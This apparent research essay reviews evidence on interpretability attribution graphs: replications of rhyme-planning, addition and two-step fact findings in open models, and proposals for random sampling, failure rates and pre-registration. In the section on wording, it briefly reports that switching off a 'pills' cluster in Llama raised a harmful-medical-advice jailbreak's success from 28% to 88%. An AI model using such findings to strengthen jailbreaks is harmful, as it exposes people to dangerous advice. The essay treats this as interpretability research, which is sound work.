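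*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, April 2026) reached the opposite conclusion about rhyming in small models. "Prolepsis" here means committing early to a later output. The paper reports "the same pattern" in two small open models as in Haiku, because interventions on rhyme features worked at only one token.

Five months later, Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, pointed out that the effect in the small models peaked at the wrong token. In Haiku it peaked at the line break, several words before the rhyme, but in the small models it peaked at the last token before the rhyming word. An intervention there can change the next word directly, so no planning is necessary. Plots of the effect at each token show a single spike in both cases, so the results look alike unless readers check where the spike is. Jacopin also found an error in the earlier code, which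 had reported rhyme features as active at that token when their true activity was zero.

In the new paper, Jacopin tested four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, injecting rhyming words at the line break and letting the models write the whole next line. This produced 8,640 lines across all conditions. In one set of tests on Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 cases, while the rhyme at the end hardly changed. When Jacopin used activation patching to replace the entire state at the line break with one from a poem that rhymed on a different sound, the new rhyme appeared in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch.

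This contrast slightly strengthens the case for planning in Haiku. Forcing a word into any model at the line break might make it appear somewhere in the line, but Haiku usually put the word at the end and wrote a line that led up to it, whereas Gemma 2 2B produced it immediately. The comparison is imperfect because Jacopin found features by the words they promote, while Lindsey and colleagues found theirs by tracing back from a completed rhyme. Features that directly promote a word may be more likely to make a model output it immediately.

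### What the open-model results say about Haiku

None of these studies examined Haiku, so they don't refute the claim that it planned "rabbit". That claim depends on the interventions in Haiku, which remain good evidence. Jacopin likewise describes the negative results as a boundary condition on the finding.

These results count against assuming that other models write couplets in the same way. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B can both rhyme, but neither seems to rely on a plan at the line break. Weaker transcoders cannot fully explain the difference from Haiku, because activation patching does not use them. Haiku may plan more because it is larger or because of how Anthropic trained it, but these studies do not show which.

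Ma and Rui's results also suggest that the "about half" figure could include false positives. In several models, they could read the rhyme from the state at the line break even though the models made almost no use of it there. Finding features for "rabbit" at Haiku's line break is therefore not enough to establish a plan. For the carrot couplet, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features and showed that they mattered, but they do not say whether they did the same for the other poems in which they found planned words.

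The carrot couplet may also be unusually good at eliciting a plan. Few words rhyme with "grab it", so a model that leaves the rhyme until the last moment could easily get stuck, whereas it can end almost any line with one of the many words that rhyme with "night". If models plan mainly when rhymes are scarce, this example would overstate how often Haiku plans in ordinary verse. Nobody has tested this, but it would be easy to compare first lines that have common rhymes with ones that have rare rhymes.

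### What a repeat on Haiku would need

Neither Haiku nor its transcoder is public, so Anthropic would have to run the study or give outsiders access. Maar and colleagues object that the original study offers a small number of persuasive examples that nobody else can reproduce. Both they and Hanna and Ameisen have released first lines that the new study could use. Anthropic could draw a few hundred of these at random, add some with rare rhymes as a separate group, and report the result for every couplet, including those that fail to rhyme.

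The researchers would also need to decide in advance what counts as a planned word, and apply the same rule at other tokens to see how often it is met by chance. Jacopin's experience suggests some further requirements for the interventions:

- **Report the strength of each intervention and the probability of the target word without it.** Jacopin notes that the original gives no steering strengths or baseline probabilities. In the small models, the best strength varied 25-fold between setups.
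- **Try more than one feature for each word.** In one setup, replacing a single feature raised the effect from 3.5 times the baseline to almost 34,000 times.
- **Do not count lines that merely repeat the injected word.** In one set of 720 lines, the number ending in the new rhyme seemed to rise from 21 to 38. After Jacopin excluded lines in which the injected word had already appeared, it fell from 20 to 4.

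A repeat of the experiment should also check whether the words before the rhyme lead up to it, for example by removing the first line and asking Haiku to fill in the last word. Otherwise, researchers could mistake a rhyme chosen only at the end of the line for a planned one.

Finally, activation patching could help separate the two explanations for the missing plans. Suppose the researchers examine 200 couplets and find planned-word features in 100. They could copy the state at each couplet's line break into another couplet with a different rhyme, and count how often the second couplet then ends with the word Haiku would have used to end the first. If Haiku always plans and the transcoder misses half the plans, the patch should work about equally well for both groups. If Haiku plans only half the time, the patch should work for the couplets with planned-word features and mostly fail for the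 others.

The patch will sometimes fail even when there is a plan. Maar and colleagues found that Gemma-3-27B could still rhyme when they blocked its access to either the last word or the line break, as long as it could access the other. If Haiku also stores the rhyme in both places, the second couplet's own last word will sometimes determine the rhyme despite the patch. That should lower the success rate in both groups, so comparing them would still be informative.

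## Testing the multi-hop and addition findings on many prompts

Unlike couplets, the sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 can all be listed. Ameisen and colleagues used all 10,000 to check what they had found in the graph for a single prompt, "calc: 36+59=". Questions that join two facts, like the one about Dallas, are harder to test exhaustively. Researchers have written tens of thousands of them, but no set covers everything a model might know.

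### All 10,000 small sums

In the graph for 36 + 59, Haiku works out the answer's last digit and approximate size in parallel. On one path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which activates one for sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size with varying precision. For example, features for "about 30" and "about 59" help activate one for sums of about 92. Only one number close to 92 ends in 5, so the paths together give 95. The diagram has no separate step for carrying the one.

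When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9 = 18. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but it gave 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn readers not to read too much into such patterns.

A grid of 100 by 100 cells, one for each pair of numbers, shows how active each feature is on other sums. A feature for sums of about 92 appears as a diagonal band, because 40 + 52 and 50 + 42 lie on the same diagonal. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 appears as regularly spaced dots. Within this range, the plot shows every sum the feature responds to, so nobody has to guess from examples.

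The researchers had looked only at text examples when they mislabelled the "6 and 9" feature as covering any sum ending in 5. That was a large error, since 1,000 of the 10,000 sums end in 5 but at most 200 add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They also struggled to tell whether a feature responded to only a few numbers or whether those numbers were just common in their text.

We have a mathematical reason to expect a step like the "6 and 9" feature on other sums too. A feature adds up its inputs and is active if the total exceeds a threshold. If it reads the two numbers directly, its total for *a* + *b* is *g*(*a*) + *h*(*b*), where *g* and *h* are the contributions of the first and second number. A feature that is active on every sum equal to 5 and on no others must be active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so *g*(1) + *h*(4) and *g*(2) + *h*(3) must both exceed the threshold. But the same four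 terms also make up *g*(1) + *h*(3) and *g*(2) + *h*(4), so at least one of those totals must exceed it too. The feature will then also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which equal 4 and 6. A model built this way therefore needs an intermediate step to recognise a sum, whichever sum the researchers pick.

Ameisen and colleagues also examined the direct connections between all features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums. Most of these connections made sense given the features' plots. For example, features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from a "7 and 8" feature as well as from the "6 and 9" feature. The last-digit path in the showcase graph is therefore one instance of a general pattern. However, these are connections in the replacement model, and they leave out effects that run through attention. The interventions described above were all on 36 + 59, so although the evidence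 about what the features respond to covers the whole grid, the evidence about what determines Haiku's answers does not.

The automated system *ADAG* traced a graph for each of the 10,000 sums in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, in about six hours on four GPUs. It found similar shortcuts, such as a cluster of neurons that tends to be active when the answer is near 40 or 140. In 18 + 24, the sum the researchers analysed in depth, switching off or doubling a single cluster never changed the model's top answer. Parallel paths may compensate for one another. The interventions were also weaker than those on Haiku, where the researchers reversed the sign of the features' activity.

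### What a graph for every sum still misses

Tracing every prompt does not help reveal a structure that no single graph can show, such as the helix that language models seem to use to represent numbers.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence for this structure by comparing a model's representations of many numbers. They found some directions that track a number's size and others whose values repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100. When they kept only these directions, the model could still do much of its addition.

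Ameisen and colleagues think the two accounts are complementary because their features for last digits and rough sizes look like more and less precise versions of the clock method. They also found important features that do not fit a repeating pattern, such as one for answers that start with 95, so the helix probably doesn't explain everything either. But a helix is visible only across many numbers, and each graph involves two numbers and their sum, so someone could read all 10,000 graphs one at a time without noticing it.

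### Fifty capital-city questions

For *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and traced them in Llama 3.1 8B. They used the model's own neurons instead of transcoder features, which avoids error nodes.

For the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups as the features in Haiku. They call this match "striking", but they already knew the six groups when they chose the 23 neurons. Their interventions are better evidence, because changing the activity of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer, although they selected the strength of the change for each group.

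Their test on the full set of questions changed the activity of a single "say a capital" neuron. This switched the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", in "a majority of examples", which could be anywhere from 26 to 49 of the 50 questions. The result suggests that the step from state to capital is widespread in this family of questions, but it does not show how often the model also takes a shortcut from the city to the capital.

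In *ADAG*, the same researchers sorted neurons into 64 clusters using all 50 questions at once, which let them look for the same cluster on different prompts. For three questions, they published the effects of switching off each cluster. The table shows two of these interventions. The normal probabilities for Los Angeles and Savannah are estimates, based on clusters that made almost no difference when switched off.

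| City in the question | Normal answer | "Capital" cluster off | City-and-state cluster off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Austin 97% | Texas 93% | Austin 53%, Oklahoma 22% |
| Los Angeles | Sacramento 93% | California 87% | Sacramento 89% |
| Savannah | Georgia 63%, Atlanta 34% | Georgia 97% | Georgia 76%, Atlanta 6% |

The model names the state every time the "capital" cluster is switched off. The clusters that link a city to its state have less consistent effects. Switching off "Dallas Texas" nearly halves the probability of "Austin", but switching off "Los Angeles California" barely affects the probability of "Sacramento". Llama may have a shortcut from Los Angeles to Sacramento, or other clusters may also indicate that the state is California. On the Savannah question, the model usually gives the wrong answer even without an intervention. A case study of Dallas alone would have missed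 both the weak Los Angeles effect and the Savannah errors.

### Swapping one state for another, 2,450 times

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tested Gemma-2-2B on swaps like the Texas-to-California one in Haiku, covering every ordered pair of the 50 states. They labelled features automatically by checking how each responded to a few short test sentences, or probes. They then suppressed the features for one state's prompt, amplified those for another's, and counted a success if the second state's capital appeared in the model's continuation.

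They repeated this for three other kinds of two-step fact. In the table, the "middle step" is the state, book, company or painter that links the two facts.

| Question | Swaps | Middle step only, fixed strength | Best setting for each swap | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 24% | 73% | 1% |
| Author of the book featuring a character | 90 | 63% | 78% | 0% |
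| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 9% | 42% | 8% |
| First name of the artist who painted a picture | 90 | 1% | 19% | 1% |

For the "best setting" column, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of feature groups, such as the state with the capital, and searched for a better intervention strength when a swap failed. They kept the best result for each swap. Random features rarely worked even with a similar search, so the labels pick out features that matter. But 73% is the share of swaps that worked in at least one setting they tried, not the success rate of any one intervention.

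The "middle step only" column is closer to the Haiku experiment. It probably understates how well such swaps can work, because the fixed strength of 20 was too high for many pairs. Most successful settings in the later search were near 2.4 or 6.9. With a well-chosen strength, the rate for state-only swaps is probably between 24% and 73%.

Some of the successes are also doubtful. In one case, the researchers amplified the features for Monet to swap a painting by Georges Seurat for one by Claude Monet. They counted the result as a hit but describe it as one in name only, because the probability of "Claude" peaked at about 6% and "Georges" remained much more likely.

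These results help show how typical the Dallas example is. With Texas as the target, 40 of 49 swaps succeeded (82%), compared with 73% for all pairs of states. Nevada, Maine and Vermont rarely worked as targets, perhaps because Gemma seldom names their capitals even without an intervention. Texas is therefore a somewhat favourable example in this model, though not an extreme one.

The differences between kinds of fact are much larger. Most swaps work for books and most fail for paintings, so studying only one kind would give a misleading picture of the other. Birardi and Paulo cannot tell whether the failures come from their labels, the graphs or the transcoder, so the low success rates for paintings do not show that Gemma skips the middle step. They include worked examples of successes and failures but warn that case studies "select for extremes", and they base their general claims on the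 full tables.

### Two-step questions by the thousand

Much larger studies have tested whether models can combine two facts without writing down the step in between. Most of these studies look at the model's answers rather than tracing its computation, so they can use thousands of questions.

An early example, *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), contains 45,595 pairs of one-step and two-step prompts covering 52 combinations of facts. But a model may get many of these right by using a memorised shortcut if the two names often appear together in its training data.

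In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) found that 85% of the questions in one earlier dataset were prone to shortcuts. They built a set of 7,232 questions by searching 4.8 billion documents and discarding any question whose starting name and answer appeared in the same document. The Dallas question would almost certainly fail this test, since many documents mention both Dallas and Austin. This fits with the shortcut in Haiku's graph.

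Yang and colleagues tested 41 models and scored each one only on questions for which it could recall both facts. The best models were right about 80% of the time when the linking fact was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of the country where a university is located, but only about 6% of the time when it was a year, as in a question about who won a Nobel Prize in the year someone was born.

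With a gap this large, an overall average depends mostly on the mix of questions. After filtering, 6,975 questions were linked by a year and only 166 by a country. A model that got 6% of the first group and 80% of the second right would score about 8% on the two groups combined. If the groups were the same size, it would score 43%.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) also reports large differences between categories of fact. Many of the frontier models tested scored zero in most categories without written reasoning, but most models had some success in at least half the categories when they could write out their reasoning.

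Newer models still have difficulty with this. *ImplicitHop* (October 2026) tested versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron with their written reasoning turned off. From memory, they correctly answered only 37% to 64% of two-step questions and at most 12% of questions with four or more steps, although they knew every fact involved. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, they correctly answered at least 94% of questions with up to three steps. The models therefore seem to have more difficulty combining facts from memory than following a short chain.

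These scores do not show how a model reached its correct answers. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examines whether models work through such questions one step at a time internally, as the Dallas diagram suggests, or use some other mechanism. According to the literature review in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), models often retrieve the linking fact correctly, but their later layers do not use it. Later layers could also fail to use a "Texas" feature that appears in a graph, unless an intervention on it changes the answer.

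The large question sets are still useful for choosing what to trace. A researcher who wants to know how Haiku joins facts could take some questions linked by places and some linked by years, instead of more state capitals. If graphs were readable only for the questions linked by places, that would be an important limit on the Dallas finding.

### When the wording changes the circuit

So far, the prompts within each family have differed mainly in their names and numbers. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) also varied the wording in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Ben went to the park, Ben gave a ball to", where the answer is "Anna". They wrote 15 versions of the sentence, put the two names at the start in both orders, and used 100 examples of each combination, for a total of 3,000 prompts.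 They ran these on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B.

Their method, ACC++, traces which signals make a model attend to one word rather than another. Attribution graphs hold this part of the computation fixed. They traced a separate circuit for each prompt that the model answered correctly, then compared every pair of circuits using the Jaccard distance. To calculate it, they divide the number of components that two circuits share by the number that appear in either, then subtract the result from 1. If two circuits have 40 components each and share 30, they have 50 distinct components between them, so the distance is 1 − 30/50 = 0.4.

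None of the models used a single circuit for the task. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two clear groups by name order. In Pythia-160M, which is similar in size and design, they grouped mainly by wording. In Gemma-2 2B, the circuits separated only weakly by name order, and two prompts with the same wording had circuits almost as different as those of two prompts chosen from the whole set.

Prompts with different circuits can still rely on the same method, because separate components can play similar roles. Franco and colleagues also found more distinct groups when they compared the exact signals than when they compared only the components involved. Even so, someone who traced one sentence in GPT-2 Small could not assume that swapping the two names would leave the circuit unchanged. Averaging over all 3,000 prompts, on the other hand, could blend two mechanisms into one that no prompt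 uses.

Franco and colleagues suggest representing each group by its most typical circuit, the one with the smallest average distance to the others in the group. This would also be a good way to choose a showcase prompt, because readers would see an example selected for its resemblance to the rest, not for being the clearest or most interesting.

Wording can change a model's behaviour as well as its circuit. Earlier researchers had written about 150 variations of a jailbreak that gets Llama to give harmful medical advice, with success rates from 0% to 88.5%. *ADAG* traced all these versions and found a cluster, active on the word "pills", that tended to have more influence in versions that failed. Switching it off in the original prompt raised the jailbreak's success rate from 28% to 88%. The researchers could identify this cluster partly because they could compare successful and unsuccessful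 wordings.

### How to test a prompt family

These studies suggest a procedure for finding out how far a showcase result extends:

1. **Define the family before tracing anything.** The definition should cover the kinds of fact, the names, the wordings, and what to do with ambiguous cases. Birardi and Paulo's prompt for Delaware, for instance, asks about Wilmington, which is also the name of a larger city in North Carolina.
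2. **Vary the names and the wording separately.** If both change at once, nobody can tell which one changed the circuit.
3. **Trace every member, including prompts that the model gets wrong.** Restricting a study to correct answers would remove the Savannah question and make the mechanism look more reliable than it is.
4. **Apply one rule for what counts as the claimed path.** For state capitals, the rule might require a state feature with a minimum influence on the answer, plus a changed answer when someone suppresses it at a fixed strength. If researchers choose the best setting for each prompt, they should also report the result for a single setting.
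5. **Report the share of all the prompts that meet the rule.** They should also break it down by kind of fact and by wording, since an average can hide differences as large as those between books and paintings.

For capitals, four cities in each of the 50 states, with five wordings for each city, would give 1,000 prompts. Computing the graphs at the speed *ADAG* traced sums would take a little over half an hour on similar hardware. Reading them by hand at an hour or more each would take months, so a program must be able to apply the rule in step 4.

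For addition, researchers can test the whole family of 10,000 sums, because a program can compute the correct answer to each one. But these prompts use only one wording and one range of numbers, so the results do not show how Haiku adds three-digit numbers or totals a bill described in a paragraph.

Factual recall has no equivalent grid. Birardi and Paulo could test every pair because the 50 states are a rare closed list, but there is no complete list of the places in each state, the ways to ask about them, the facts a given model knows, or the ways two facts can be linked. Researchers can trace every prompt they write, but the share they report will apply only to the family of prompts they defined.

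## Sampling prompts at random and reporting a failure rate

A test on one prompt family shows how common a mechanism is within that family, but not how likely researchers are to get a useful graph for the next prompt they care about. For that, they need a failure rate, which is the share of attempted prompts whose graphs give no satisfactory explanation. The most reliable way to estimate it is to sample prompts at random.

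To report a failure rate for randomly sampled prompts, researchers choose a sampling frame (the population of prompts they want to learn about) and state which prompts they will exclude. They draw the sample before looking at any graph, and decide in advance what will count as a failure. More than one person then judges the graphs, and the researchers report every attempt. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues drew a random sample and computed the graphs, but did not report how many a person could explain.

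### The 260 random prompts

Ameisen and colleagues took short sequences from the Pile, a large public collection of text, leaving out its books. To filter out "boring" tokens, they kept only next tokens that their 18-layer research model predicts correctly but with less than 80% confidence. They limited the set to 260 because graphs took a lot of compute.

The paper lists five of these prompts, chosen at random, with links to the graphs. In one, the model has to continue a farewell with "Good luck". Three of the five read like patents, including one about an optical fiber that is "optically coupled". The "ordinary text" in this evaluation is therefore not much like everyday chatbot use.

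The filter removes all the model's mistakes, so the sample cannot show how often a graph explains an error. It also removes the most confident predictions, which can still be interesting. Haiku gives "Austin" a probability of 98%, so the same filter applied to Haiku would exclude the Dallas prompt.

For these graphs, the researchers report average completeness and replacement scores. On a separate set of 20 prompts, they switched off every feature in turn and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence predicted from the graph and the actual effect on other features. These are useful checks on the method, but a graph can pass them and still make no sense to its readers. The researchers write that they "still rely heavily on subjective evaluation" to judge interpretability.

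The five published examples are too few to estimate the failure rate. If a reader could explain all five graphs, or none of them, the failure rate for the whole population could still differ from the rate among those five by as much as 45 percentage points (at 95% confidence).

### Starting from a model's mistakes

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* comes closer to a full count, though it uses a different kind of graph. It examines whether interpretability can explain the mistakes language models make on standard benchmarks. The researchers ran small Qwen3 models on all of one coding benchmark and on random samples from three others, and collected 926 failures.

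For each failure, they looked for the first token where the answer went wrong and for an alternative that would have avoided the error. In one case, a user asks for a travel itinerary without commas and the model writes "In the land of thy golden halls,". The comma is the wrong token, and "and" is the alternative. A case counted as clean only if the alternative led to a correct answer and the model's odds favored the wrong token by at least 2.7 to 1.

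Between 17% and 41% of the failures passed, depending on the benchmark. The researchers excluded most of the others because they could not find a suitable alternative token, which happened for about two-thirds of the failures on the instruction-following and agent benchmarks. Many mistakes are not confined to a single token, so this is not a weakness of the graphs.

For the clean cases, the researchers first made a heatmap showing which words in the prompt had pushed the model towards the wrong token. This was enough to explain the comma example, where the word "commas" did not push the smallest model away from writing a comma but did push a larger model away. When the heatmap did not reveal the cause, they examined an attribution graph.

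The researchers chart the outcomes for each benchmark. Their tables on agreement between annotators also give approximate numbers, because the annotators classified the pattern behind a failure only if they could explain it:

| Benchmark | Failures collected | Clean cases | Clean cases explained | Explained, as a share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 265 | 20.8% | 18 of 21 | About 18% |
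| MATH | 91 | 40.7% | 5 of 16 | About 13% |
| EvalPlus (coding) | 270 | 19.6% | 36 of 53 | About 13% |
| GAIA2 (agent tasks) | 300 | 17.0% | More than half | 9% to 17% |

So roughly 10% to 20% of the original failures ended with an explanation. Someone who read only about the clean cases would get a much better impression of the method. The last two columns are rough because some of the counts were made before the annotators had settled their definitions. The study's totals are also inconsistent, since an appendix gives 57 clean cases for the first three benchmarks, while the percentages in the table imply about 145.

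The graphs may have contributed very little. A heatmap alone was enough to explain 34 of the 57 cases in the appendix. In their first round, the annotators could explain 35 of 56 cases from the same benchmarks using either a heatmap or a graph. If these are mostly the same cases, the graphs explained hardly any that the heatmaps didn't, although differences in labelling could hide a few more.

These rates do not carry over to the graphs in the Anthropic papers. Each node here is the model's whole internal state at one token and layer, whereas a transcoder would give separate features that someone can label. Using whole states makes it possible to trace very long prompts, such as those in GAIA2, which average more than 12,000 tokens, but the graph shows only where influence flows, not what it represents. The researchers think this is why many of the math errors remained unexplained. In one,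 the model had to calculate 1.0175^20, which is about 1.41, but wrote 1.40. Explaining that error probably requires tracing the calculation through individual neurons.

The method also did much better on an automatic test than at helping people understand failures. For 60 randomly selected failures, the researchers hid the prompt tokens that the method rated most influential until the model stopped preferring the wrong token. This worked every time, after an average of 1.7 tokens, but the annotators could explain only five of 16 clean math cases.

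### Choosing the prompts

The right sampling frame depends on what researchers want to use the graphs for:

| Sampling frame | What the failure rate would show | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | How often graphs explain routine next-word prediction | Many of the predictions are dull |
| Requests to a chatbot | How useful graphs are for studying everyday use | Many requests and answers are too long to trace |
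| Mistakes on a benchmark | How useful graphs are for finding the causes of errors | Many mistakes do not come down to one token |
| One prompt family, such as state capitals | How often graphs work for that task | The rate may be very different for other tasks |

Earlier interpretability studies often sampled at random, but they mostly sampled features. For example, in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two authors inspected 30 random features from each autoencoder. They excluded dead features, which were never active in 100,000 inputs, and state that their percentages leave these out.

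A sample of features can't replace a sample of prompts. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowdworkers rated how interpretable features were from 0 to 100. Random features scored 52.8 on average, while the 30 most influential features for each of two tasks scored 62.3 and 81.5. The researchers chose those features for influence, not clarity, so the features that matter in a graph may be clearer than most. But a reader can understand every feature in a graph and still not see how they combine to produce the answer.

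After choosing a frame, researchers need to say how many prompts each filter removes, because the failure rate applies only to the prompts that remain. They should also publish the random seed, the number that determines which prompts a program draws, before they compute any graphs. Otherwise they could try several seeds and keep the sample with the clearest graphs.

Researchers also need a rule for choosing the output token. A chatbot's answer may contain hundreds of tokens, each with its own graph. If they draw the prompts at random but choose the tokens themselves, they can still favour the graphs that work. A simple rule would be to pick a random token from the first sentence of the answer.

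### Deciding what counts as a failure

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, show why the selection criterion has to be set before the results are seen. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for a model to make another decision. In one example, a model rejects a woman's loan application. If the best explanation is the one that changes the fewest facts, the lender has to tell her that she would have got the loan as a man with a slightly higher income. The lender can avoid this by switching to a standard measure of distance, which ranks an explanation about her income, job and age first. Both criteria are reasonable, so an outsider who saw only the second would have little reason to be suspicious.

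Researchers who define a satisfactory graph after reading their graphs have the same freedom, even if they don't mean to mislead anyone. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) recommends setting numerical pass marks before the analysis, so that a claim that falls short "cannot be silently re-scoped to a weaker form".

For attribution graphs, researchers could count a prompt as a success only if:

- within two hours, a reader writes down a path from the prompt to the output that explains why the model preferred its answer to a named alternative;
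- the reader predicts how the output will change if someone suppresses a particular step on that path;
- the intervention has the predicted effect at a strength that the researchers fixed beforehand.

The named alternative is borrowed from *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*. It would catch graphs like the one for the Second World War question, which has a clear path to "B" but does not show how the model chose 1945 over 1865.

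The prediction resembles a step in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), in which an AI agent must state the expected result of an experiment before running it. If the experiment refutes the agent's hypothesis, the agent proposes another. A study of failure rates would need to limit the number of attempts, because a reader with unlimited guesses will eventually guess correctly.

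Readers will disagree even with a written criterion. Two annotators for *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* independently classified cases as explained by the heatmap, explained only by the graph, or not explained. At first they agreed on 71% of the instruction-following cases, 50% of the math cases and 47% of the coding cases. Choosing among the three labels at random would produce about 33% agreement. After discussing their definitions, the annotators agreed on 88% of another 34 coding cases. If one team calls a graph "satisfying" without a definition or a second reader, another team might well disagree.

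Raters should also not know which result the researchers hope for. For *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), raters judged 150 random features from one language model and 192 from another, in random order and without knowing which type of autoencoder each came from. The paper discloses that a bug partly undid the blinding for one group. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) used a similar design with five raters and 81 autoencoders. Both studies were meant to compare autoencoders. The first had only one rater per feature, so it could not measure how often two people would disagree about the same feature.

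Two readers who agree can still be wrong, because both may accept a plausible story too easily. Mixing in some graphs from a randomised copy of the model would show how often this happens.

### Reporting every attempt

Some prompts won't produce a usable graph, because the program may run out of memory or pruning may leave almost nothing. Researchers need to decide beforehand how to count these prompts, which are failures for anyone who wanted them explained.

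*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) is a good precedent from circuit research. It tests how much a circuit in GPT-2 Small depends on the researchers' choices of method. The researchers registered their plan before the main analysis and drafted two abstracts so that they could not present either result as a surprise. They report that 8,279 of 15,840 combinations of choices (52.3%) produced no circuit under one of their rules. If a study of attribution graphs lost the same share of its prompts and readers could explain 60% of the remaining graphs, the success rate across all its prompts would be 29%.

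Repeated attempts need the same care. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), a study from outside interpretability, forbids rerunning a valid test to get a better result. When one run kept failing, the researchers committed before the fifth attempt to recording it as missing if it failed again, which it did. They had also promised to report a null result as prominently as a positive one.

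Researchers can still explore their data after the planned analysis, as long as they say so. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) identifies the analyses its authors added during revision and reports that one effect was specific to the dataset where they first found it.

Registered reports, a format well established in psychology, go further than these plans. Reviewers assess a study's question and methods before anyone collects the data, and the journal agrees in principle to publish whatever the result. The format would suit a study of failure rates, because a rate of 20% would be as useful to know as one of 80%.

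Selection is much harder for outsiders to detect afterwards. Hinns and colleagues found that even auditors with full access to the procedure often could not distinguish cherry-picked explanations from others. They therefore recommend standard procedures over trying to detect cherry-picking later. Keeping a record takes little extra work. For example, the software used by He and colleagues saved an entry for each graph with the task, the file's location and whether the code was correct. A similar log could include skipped prompts and the readers' verdicts.

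### How many prompts to read

The table shows how precisely random samples of different sizes would measure a success rate of a quarter, roughly the share Lindsey and colleagues estimate for their own prompts. The intervals use Wilson's method, a standard formula that works well for small samples. The hours are for one reader spending one to two hours on each graph.

| Prompts | Successes | 95% interval for the success rate | Reading time |
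|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 11.2% to 46.9% | 20 to 40 hours |
| 100 | 25 | 17.5% to 34.3% | 100 to 200 hours |
| 260 | 65 | 20.1% to 30.6% | 260 to 520 hours |
| 1,000 | 250 | 22.4% to 27.8% | 1,000 to 2,000 hours |

With 260 prompts, the margin of error is about five percentage points. Reading them would take one person six to 13 weeks of full-time work, and a second reader would double that. The second reader could save time by judging only a random subset, which is enough to estimate how often the two readers disagree.

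The hours are uncertain because Lindsey and colleagues' figure of one to two hours applies to cases in which the method works. A messy graph could take much longer if the reader keeps trying, or only minutes if it is obviously hopeless. A two-hour limit caps the time spent on each graph and makes the result easier to interpret, because the failure rate is then the share of graphs that a trained reader cannot explain in two hours.

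For most purposes, 100 prompts would be enough. An interval of 17.5% to 34.3% for the success rate is wide, but it would show that the method fails more often than it works but still works too often to dismiss. Using 1,000 prompts would make the interval about a third as wide for ten times the work, and would not correct for a badly chosen sampling frame or a reader who judges the graphs too leniently.

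A very small sample can be misleading even if it contains no failures. If researchers drew ten prompts at random and could explain every graph, the failure rate could still be about 26%, because a method that fails 26% of the time has a 5% chance of succeeding ten times in a row (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). The published case studies provide even less evidence about the failure rate, because the researchers chose cases where the method had worked.

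### Whether random prompts are worth the effort

Random prompts are useful for estimating how often the method fails, even though most random text is dull. Analyzing a sample of 100 takes little time compared with the time other people will spend using the method. The dullness is a good reason not to use random prompts to make discoveries. Few researchers would want to spend two hours finding out why a model wrote "coupled" after "optically", and they might learn more by spending that time on a jailbreak.

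Researchers can also make a random sample more interesting by stratifying it, which means dividing the population into groups and drawing at random within each one. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) samples features this way, grouping them by how often they are active. For prompts, the groups could be ordinary text, factual questions and requests that a model should refuse.

The results then need weighting. Suppose researchers draw 100 prompts from each of three groups of chatbot requests (the numbers are invented):

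| Type of request | Share of all requests | Graphs explained |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and editing | 70% | 10 of 100 |
| Factual questions | 10% | 40 of 100 |
| Arithmetic and logic | 20% | 25 of 100 |

They explained 75 of 300 graphs, or 25%. But writing and editing make up 70% of requests, and they explained only 10% of those graphs, so the success rate for requests in general is 0.7 × 10% + 0.1 × 40% + 0.2 × 25% = 16%. The separate rates are probably more useful than either total, because someone planning to study factual questions can look up the rate for those.

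It would also help to record separately whether the reader could explain each graph and whether the graph was interesting, because a clear graph of a dull prediction is a success for the method even if nobody would publish it.

### Using AI models as readers

If AI models could judge graphs, people would need to spend almost no time reading them. Systems such as *ADAG* already describe graphs automatically, and AI raters have become common in studies of features. For example, *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) had four people and two AI models use the same rubric to rate pictures representing 100 random features.

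The evidence on how well AI raters match people is encouraging but limited. In *C²R* (2026), three people and GPT-5-mini predicted whether features would be active on pieces of text, and their answers matched 97.3% of the time. The interpretability scores calculated from those predictions were less similar, with a correlation of 0.74. Predicting when one feature is active is also much easier than judging whether a whole graph explains an answer.

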